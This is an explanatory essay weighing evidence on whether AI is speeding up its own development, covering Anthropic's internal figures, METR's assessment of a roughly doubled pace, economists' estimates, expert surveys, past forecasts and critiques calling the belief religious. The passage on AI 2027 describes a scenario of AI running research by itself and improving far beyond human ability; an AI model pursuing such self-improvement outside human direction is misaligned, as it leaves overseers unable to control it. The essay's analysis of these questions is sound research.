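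### Anthropic's figures about itself

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

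Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that an eightfold increase more than doubles a researcher's output (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagreed. The assumption about the code is the weak point, since an AI can easily write three lines where one would do.

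The fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff. Respondents estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, than they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower and cited METR's work on overestimation. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already found that another staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

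The staff may also have understood the question in different ways. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a strict interpretation: all the company's AI assistance would have to be worth as much to it as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much. An engineer who finishes a piece of code in a quarter of the usual time could honestly report a fourfold gain without meeting this standard.

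Anthropic's tests of Claude are easier to interpret than its staff polls because the tests measure what the model did. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about threefold on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result does not imply a 52-fold gain in real training.

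In another test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, for a strong model no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, for one trained on the correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed all the experiments themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

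This fits Salvaggio's view that AI does best where a computer can check the answer. Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It then showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude's choice or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

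Those percentages are less impressive than they sound, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than the people it works for.

Anthropic has also run into the kind of limit Thorstad had in mind. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck. The company now has Claude review every proposed change too. It estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, leaving the rest for people to find.

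None of this evidence measures how fast the models themselves are improving, and it comes from a company that was preparing to go public, as Fortune (2026) noted.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct test so far of whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

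The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
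| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. The range of estimates from different methods matters more than the 95% interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The other methods make different assumptions, for example about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well. The lowest estimate from these methods, 1.1 times, would leave almost no acceleration to explain.

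The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also suggests that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Brinsa mentions that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow period before late 2025, in which case part of the speed-up was a return to normal.

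Data from unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone could argue from public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. The newer internal models are inconsistent with this, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The difference matters for the intelligence explosion because a single jump could come from one good idea, while continuing feedback should keep the pace high.

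METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading of the 80% is that without AI it would now be 1.2 times the earlier pace. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

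News coverage often left out that METR's conclusion was about well-specified tasks, which benchmarks can score. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. It is much less clear whether the models have improved as quickly at open-ended work, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also notes.

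### Evidence that readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR disclosed that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

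METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR seems to have been candid, but outsiders still largely have to trust its judgement. A critic who demands public evidence can reasonably give more weight to the published benchmark analysis than to the conclusion METR drew from private data.

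The private data showed one case in which Anthropic had described its progress cautiously in public. Its August risk report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

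The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when its progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

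### How much faster are the researchers?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a doubled pace means AI must be making researchers far more than twice as fast.

1. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to account for all of the acceleration. Suppose the two used to contribute equally. To double the total, software must then improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of 2 to 3.
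2. Improving software takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster than before, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress. That makes 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after some months researchers need still more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra arrives at about 10 times.

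She compares this to putting every researcher in a "time warp bubble" where ten days pass for each day outside. The estimate matches some informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR rightly regarded those polls as very loose evidence, since staff voted with emoji reactions.

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but later came to think that such numbers were implausible. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) considers what Anthropic would give up to keep a sevenfold speed-up. Making one person work seven times as fast is worth more than hiring six colleagues, because colleagues have to coordinate. On his assumptions, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than lose its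 best AI models, but he doubts that its researchers would agree.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 10% to 12% faster.

This is a useful check on the polls because it makes people think about a trade instead of just naming a multiple. But OpenAI's question compared two AI models, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and the full benefit of AI must be larger than 1.3. The absurd 98% figure may come from a fault in the formula and not in the sevenfold estimate, since a formula that describes a modest change in staffing may fail badly for a company that has dismissed almost everyone.

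Tadepalli's better objection is to the second step of Cotra's argument: METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more computing power to test their extra ideas. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli estimates that doubling the growth rate of computing power for experiments would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. AI would then have to account for much less of the acceleration, and he expects the two causes to be about equally important.

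AI deserves part of the credit for the extra experiments in an estimate of how much it has contributed, because it made them worth running. But the experiments also required more computing power from outside, so they don't help show that the feedback can sustain itself without larger outside inputs.

### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This suggests that AI assistance doesn't automatically double a leading company's pace of progress. AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One of its new models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to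 more computing power and organisational investment.

This is good evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without visibly changing the pace of its research. It is also a reason not to read Anthropic's 80% as AI's share of the code, since that share and AI's share of the acceleration are different quantities that happen to have similar values.

The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seemed to contradict the report. In an interview that The News International covered, he called recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible. AI could be doing a lot of useful work while the remaining problems get harder, so that progress stays on its old trend instead of slowing down. Naam suspects this is happening across the industry. The situation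 at the lab may also have changed between the report and the interview. If the two statements do conflict, the October report deserves more weight because it contains measurements.

Tadepalli also takes Google's recent success as evidence that help from AI does not yet decide which company leads. Google's new Gemini models have largely closed the public gap with Anthropic and OpenAI, though many people thought Google had fallen behind because those companies had stronger internal models to help with their research. He notes that DeepMind's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic.

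Google's recovery is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. The company can buy enormous amounts of computing power and learn from its competitors' published work, so it could keep up with a rival whose AI was speeding up research. If ideas spread as easily as Hanson expected, some of the benefits of Anthropic's acceleration would reach other companies.

### What a doubled pace implies

METR's assessment strongly supports the weak version of the belief, that AI helps to improve AI. Even critics of METR's figures accept this, but they disagree about whether the effect is closer to 10% or 100%. The complaint from December 2025 that there was no empirical evidence therefore no longer applies to this version.

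A doubled pace does not establish the middle version, in which progress keeps speeding up without ever larger inputs from outside. Anthropic kept hiring people and adding computing power throughout the year, so nobody has seen what effect the feedback would have without those additions.

A constant AI boost to research may not sustain a faster pace of progress. Suppose that software efficiency and research effort normally both triple every year, as in Cunningham and colleagues' model. Doubling the pace means that efficiency grows ninefold each year, which requires research effort to grow ninefold too. If the usual sources still triple effort each year, AI has to triple it again every year. A fourfold boost from AI would have to become 12-fold a year later and 36-fold the year after that to keep progress at double its old pace. If the boost stayed fourfold, progress would gradually return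 to its old rate.

So the important question is whether the models improve enough during a year of doubled progress to produce the next year's increase. Tom Davidson of Forethought, whose model with Eth predicted an acceleration after full automation, addresses this in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) by dividing the loop into three stages.

In the first stage, a more capable AI provides more research labour. Davidson thinks METR's findings show this stage to be much stronger than he had believed, because two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced a very large increase in labour. In the second, the extra labour increases total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power prevents it. He changed his mind only slightly about this stage. In the third, more research effort produces a more capable AI, and he now thinks this stage is a bit stronger too.

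His caution about the second stage is justified. METR's finding is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that extra labour hardly helps unless computing power also grows faster. If unlimited labour could at most double the speed of research, as in the harshest case in the previous models, AI labour alone could not have made software improve 2.5 times as fast. But the finding does not rule out a bottleneck at several times today's pace, or show whether the best new algorithms work only in ever larger models. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, though Anthropic removed METR's analysis of several specific ones. Davidson concludes that the evidence makes an intelligence explosion more likely but that it "could still go either way".

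Cotra's article has a much more dramatic subtitle: "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She reasons that better AI speeds up researchers more, which produces better AI sooner, and so on. Her conclusion depends mostly on this compounding, as a simple calculation with made-up assumptions shows. If the last two years' worth of progress took one year, the next year could go in several ways.

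| Assumption about the next 12 months | Progress, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| The pace returns to its old level | 1 |
| The pace stays doubled | 2 |
| Each further two years' worth takes half as long as the last, but never less than three months | 6 |
| As above, with no minimum | Unlimited |

Ord's objection about generation times applies to the last row, since a new model still takes months to train. The third row includes a limit of that kind, and making six years' progress in one year would still transform the field. But METR's data cannot distinguish between the second, third and fourth rows, because the data show only that the pace has risen once, and compounding requires it to keep rising.

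Even the fastest row is a forecast only about AI research, and superintelligence would also require surpassing experts in other fields. Tadepalli points out that many people who expect slow progress already accept that AI might become superhuman at AI research. They doubt that it would then quickly surpass experts at everything else, because other fields need data that an AI company doesn't have. METR's assessment contains no evidence about that step. The doubt is similar to Kelly's complaint about thinkism, although an AI superhuman only at AI research would already satisfy Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines.

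The evidence does not directly support the strong version, in which AI far surpasses human ability within days to months. METR observed a change over a year, at a company where people still ran the research. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

The forecasters' record should also make both sides less confident. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR's central estimate is right, Greenblatt, a careful sceptic of the fourfold productivity claim, underestimated the speed-up. If the true figure is nearer the bottom of METR's range, he was right and many people have overreacted to the assessment.

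Another year of data may do less to settle this than it normally would, because the tests are becoming less informative. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models already score too near the maximum for further improvement to show. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. A self-sustaining acceleration could therefore begin while the usual benchmarks showed progress levelling off.

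## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

Most people can't check METR's private evidence or choose between the economists' models, but they can look at what AI researchers believe and which forecasters have been right so far.

### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey with a direct question about an intelligence explosion, held in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and most questions went to a random subset of them.

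In one question, respondents assessed the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this was broadly correct. This does not imply a 50% chance of an explosion, because the argument is only that the feedback "could" have this effect, and it is conditional on AI already doing the research. The survey also included two more concrete questions about what would follow once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

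| Median probability | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at every profession | 10% | 60% |

A respondent who gave these median answers should give the strong version of the belief at most a 10% chance. The answers have hardly changed since 2016, when the medians were the same except that the last figure was 50%. Between 2022 and 2023, the arrival of ChatGPT moved the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task from 2060 to 2047, but it did not change their views about what would happen after that.

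All of these estimates are rough. Respondents gave a date of 2116 when asked about machines doing every occupation instead of every task, nearly seventy years later for almost the same event. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, so this sample is probably the least skewed of those available. But the survey is three years old, and its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

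Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons than surveys do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

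Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen of the 25 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 11 people did both. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

People at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas, and often expected good ideas to be harder for AI. Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen sceptical arguments fail. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers tend to leave academia for the companies,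 and that the companies need to impress investors.

The sample was not random. Seven participants had written papers on automated research or explosion scenarios, eight came through workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. Nearly all of them had therefore already thought about the question, which may not be true of most AI researchers. The interviewers did ask for people who would disagree. A training programme for AI safety researchers funded the study, and Krueger openly opposes work on recursive self-improvement. The counts are also rough, because Field coded the themes alone and used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts. The study collected a useful range of reasons, but it can't show what proportion of AI researchers hold each view.

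### The warning of September 2026

A year after those interviews, 22 researchers and policy experts jointly urged governments to prepare for the possibility that AI will compress years of progress into months or less. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), was signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also signed, though Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that everyone wrote in a personal capacity.

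Chan and colleagues take their main figure from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put the return to research at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If it stayed in that range after full automation and no other obstacle slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 18 months. But Chan and colleagues list several such obstacles, including shortages of computing power and training runs that last three months or more. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would matter. They also accept that AI does not yet help with research enough to trigger an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close.

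Some of this caution disappeared as the warning spread. Chan and colleagues wrote that the evidence for overcoming the obstacles was "mixed and in some cases indirect". GovAI, a research organisation that took part, published a summary on its website, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which kept the word "preliminary" but left out "mixed". Olson (2026) wrote in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, but later in the article described one as far from certain.

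A joint letter is also weaker evidence of expert opinion than a survey, because nobody counts the people who would have refused to sign. The signatories include Davidson and Eth, who built one of the models that the case relies on, but none of the critics discussed so far. The signatories from AI companies have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but they have a financial interest in people believing that their products are powerful. The letter refutes the idea that only transhumanists and amateurs take an intelligence explosion seriously, but it can't show that most experts expect one.

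### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

The early believers' poor record of prediction is a reason to trust their opinions less. Vinge wrote in 1993 that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." That period ended in 2023, when the best model, GPT-4, fell far short of superhuman intelligence. Vinge also gave a wider window, which ends in 2030.

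Yudkowsky's predictions were further off. In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, he extrapolated computing speeds to predict a Singularity in 2021. Around 2001 the Singularity Institute expected to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", but it never built one.

Kurzweil has done best of the three. His 2005 forecast of human-level AI in 2029 seemed wild to many people at the time, and even in 2023 the typical AI researcher's date was 2047. His forecast now looks quite plausible, though it has three years to run. His date for the Singularity, 2045, is too far away to judge.

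The doubters erred in the other direction. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to Kurzweil's book, Aaronson (2008) guessed that human-level AI would be "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. He also doubted that the singularity would come before 2045 "or even 2300". AI still can't do everything a person can, but GPT-6 has solved Millennium Prize problems, and a forecast of centuries now looks far too long. Aaronson has since written about how wrong he was.

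Yudkowsky, who by then had stopped giving dates, objected in a comment under Aaronson's post. He thought Aaronson was "confusing your ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty". He wrote that people had thought flight was fifty years away when it was five. Aaronson's forecast would have been better if he had followed this advice. But in the same comment Yudkowsky said Moore's law would be no use for predicting AI, and Kurzweil, who relied on hardware trends, seems to have come closer than either of them.

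Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They expected that at the end of this century people would "still be wondering if the singularity is near". Nobody can check that prediction until 2100. Their main reason for it was that software clever enough for a singularity would require "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". That reason has already failed, because engineers have since built language models that outperform most people at many intellectual tasks without any such understanding.

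Naam explained his doubts in 2014 in guest posts on the novelist Charles Stross's blog, including "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears". He argued that companies wanted AI for particular jobs and had little reason to build minds with purposes of their own. He gave no date, but the companies' priorities have since changed a great deal. Smith's introduction to Naam's 2026 essay cites Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that AI able to do AI research is the company's top priority, ahead of models that sell. Chollet's 2017 essay also contained no dated forecast that events could prove wrong.

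These forecasters are famous and other writers still quote them, so they are not a fair sample. With enough forecasts to choose from, at least one date was bound to look accurate.

### How often forecasters have been too low

Larger groups have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Respondents to the 2023 survey thought that 33 of 39 tasks would probably be feasible for AI within ten years. Solving a Millennium Prize problem was one of the six they expected to take longer, but AI did it in about three years.

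Late in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, about AI research. In its report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so the miss was smaller than the percentages suggest. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved three between them. But in earlier work the institute had found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

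Expertise in a subject doesn't seem to make people much better at forecasting it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the subject experts did about as well overall as the superforecasters.

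This bias does not always hold, however. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters surveyed about 2025 were, as a group, about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI discusses what forecasters should learn from having overshot. So it would be a mistake to move every forecast forward by a few years.

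### AI 2027

The best-known recent forecast by believers is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI can do research tasks under human direction at the start of 2027. It later runs open-ended research projects by itself, then improves itself far beyond human ability before the end of the year.

The AI Futures Project has acknowledged that its scenario overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, partly because METR had not yet published its trial with programmers. The group later estimated that AI reached that level of speedup only in late 2025, though it remains very unsure of the figures.

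The scenario has held up better since. Its fictional leading company was making algorithmic progress 50% faster with AI's help by early 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, which suggests that at least one real company has now passed that mark. The description of early 2027 also looks about right. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Naam headed one part of his September essay "The Real World Looks Nothing Like METR or AI 2027", but he wrote it before METR's assessment came out.

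AI 2027 has so far been roughly right that AI would become a very useful research assistant, but many calmer forecasters also expected this. Its distinctive claim is about the twelve months that follow.

### Forecasts of runaway speed

Nearly every forecast about an explosion has a condition attached, and none of the conditions has yet been met in full.

| Forecast | What it claims about speed | When anyone can score it |
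|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | A runaway "perhaps in the blink of an eye" | After the first superhuman machine |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | AIs double their own speed in two years, then one year, then six months, and so on | After AI reaches human level and takes over the research |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Sixteen years from human-level AI to the Singularity | Up to sixteen years after human-level AI |
| Naam, 2014 | AIs "Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", because each gain in intelligence is harder than the last | After AI does its own research |
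| AI 2027, 2025 | From about human level to superintelligence within a year | At the end of 2027 |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | The pace could rise tenfold in about 18 months | After AI research is fully automated |

An intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the next, which the dates of past milestones don't reveal. AI could have reached every milestone so far through more chips, more money and more human researchers, without contributing to its own improvement. Someone who drew a straight line through past benchmark scores could have predicted many of those milestones without any view about self-improvement. Doubters were wrong when they said that AI would not write good software or prove important theorems, but this doesn't show that they are also wrong about an explosion.

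Rapid progress in AI's abilities may even count slightly against an explosion. Twenty years ago, many people would have expected an AI that could solve Millennium Prize problems and write most of a company's code to transform the pace of AI research. Such AI now exists, and the best estimate is that it has doubled that pace at the company where it seems to have helped most. The more capable AI becomes without an explosion, the more capability an explosion must require. Believers can fairly answer that people still slow the work down, and that the effect will be much larger once they don't.

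The doubters' good record on speed is also weak evidence. Anyone who has predicted "no explosion this year" every year since 1965 has always been right, but so have most believers, because they expected an explosion only after machines took over the research. A forecaster's success in another field is no better guide. Smith recommends Naam partly because Naam foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries. That shows good judgement about technologies whose costs fall steadily, but those technologies don't design their own successors, as self-modifying AI supposedly would.

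Even within AI, skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. Epoch AI notes that two people can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because one thinks the benchmarks measure the wrong things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats it as an open question how accuracy over two or three years relates to accuracy over five to eight.

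The underestimates do matter indirectly. If AI keeps arriving sooner than people expect, fully automated research may too, which would test the theory earlier. This should worry anyone who was relying on having decades to prepare, but it doesn't make the theory more likely to be true.

Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether AI progress will speed up or level off, and they doubt that new data will settle the question. They found that people with different views make different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same evidence may not change either side's mind. Forecasts with a number and a deadline would make it harder for each side to keep its view regardless of the evidence. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a small pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters. They asked for the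 probability that AI progress would more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027.

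## Arguments that belief in an intelligence explosion is religious or ideological

Some critics focus more on why people expect an intelligence explosion than on how AI improves. They say that believers hold the view on faith, that it comforts people who fear death, that it comes from a dangerous ideology, or that it makes money. None of these charges could show that an explosion won't happen, but they may affect whom people should trust, since most people have to rely on what others tell them about AI.

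### The charge of faith

Selmer Bringsjord, one of the commentators who rejected Chalmers's argument, has made the most formal case that belief in the Singularity is religious. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, by Bringsjord and Bringsjord, outlined the case in 2011, and Paul Bello joined them for the full version in 2012. They focused on "weighty and unseen" claims, meaning claims about something momentous that nobody can yet observe. They based this category on the New Testament's description of faith as being certain of what we do not see, and they thought the claim that the Singularity will arrive within a century clearly belonged in it.

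They distinguished three views of what could justify such a belief:

- Rationalism demands an argument. In its strong form the believer needs a proof, and in its moderate form at least one "evident" argument.
- Empiricism demands that people directly perceive the thing in question.
- Fideism holds that one should believe without evidence, or even against it.

"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" argues that neither rational argument nor empirical evidence supports belief in the Singularity. It first attacks Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI. It is logically possible, the paper argues, that human minds belong to a more powerful mathematical class than ordinary computers, such as machines that can finish infinitely many steps. If so, AI on ordinary computers could never match people. The paper holds that this possibility, even unproven, makes the premise uncertain, and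 that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. As for empirical evidence, it notes that a sharp toddler in 2011 used language far better than any computer. It concludes that believers are fideists, people who believe on faith, whether or not the Singularity happens.

Vinge's reply appeared alongside the full version. He thought pure rationalism was not much use outside mathematics. Scientists combine reasoning with experiments, but people can rarely run experiments on future technology, so they have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true. He also answered a complaint that believers never explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from the human kind. He suggested taking a machine that passes the Turing test, in which judges can't tell it from a person in conversation, and running it much faster. He called this "weak superhumanity" because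 he expected a lot more. He also accepted a little faith, since entrepreneurs without any would fail less often but also invent less.

Vinge was right that the tests are too strict. A scientist who expects higher sea levels in 2100 can neither prove nor directly perceive them, but isn't relying on faith. The Bringsjords allowed for weaker forms of each view, and a weak rationalism would presumably accept an argument that makes its conclusion probable. But then they would have to show that Chalmers's premise is improbable, not just uncertain. Their toddler example no longer supports their case either, because language models now converse better than any toddler.

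In the discussion under jfm's *[LINK] Charlie Stross* (2011), a LessWrong commenter raised the simpler objection that a fideist thinks evidence is unnecessary, whereas most believers on the forum thought they needed evidence and had it, so "the worst they can be is wrong". This objection seems correct. Another commenter called Selmer Bringsjord "a complete joke" because of an unrelated argument he had made about soap films, reasoning of a kind believers object to when critics use it on them.

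### Immortality and the rapture

In the same 2012 book, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared the works of Kurzweil, Bostrom and the roboticist Hans Moravec with the Bible, Anselm, Maimonides and Luther, and found similar promises of a life after the body dies. To explain the appeal of these promises, she cited Freud's views on religion, as well as terror management theory, according to which people hold certain beliefs partly to protect themselves from the fear of death. She accepted that none of this falsifies either the Singularity hypothesis or religion.

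Proudfoot also examined the idea that a person is a pattern that could leave the brain and continue in a computer. If a computer can run one copy of someone, it can run two. The two copies are distinct, so they can't both be the original person, and neither has a better claim to be that person than the other. This is a problem for people who hope to live forever as software. It doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because each AI can build a separate successor.

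The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen agreed with Proudfoot about the resemblance but suggested a simpler explanation. He thought that even a staunch atheist grows up surrounded by the idea of an afterlife and may be tempted to reinterpret it scientifically.

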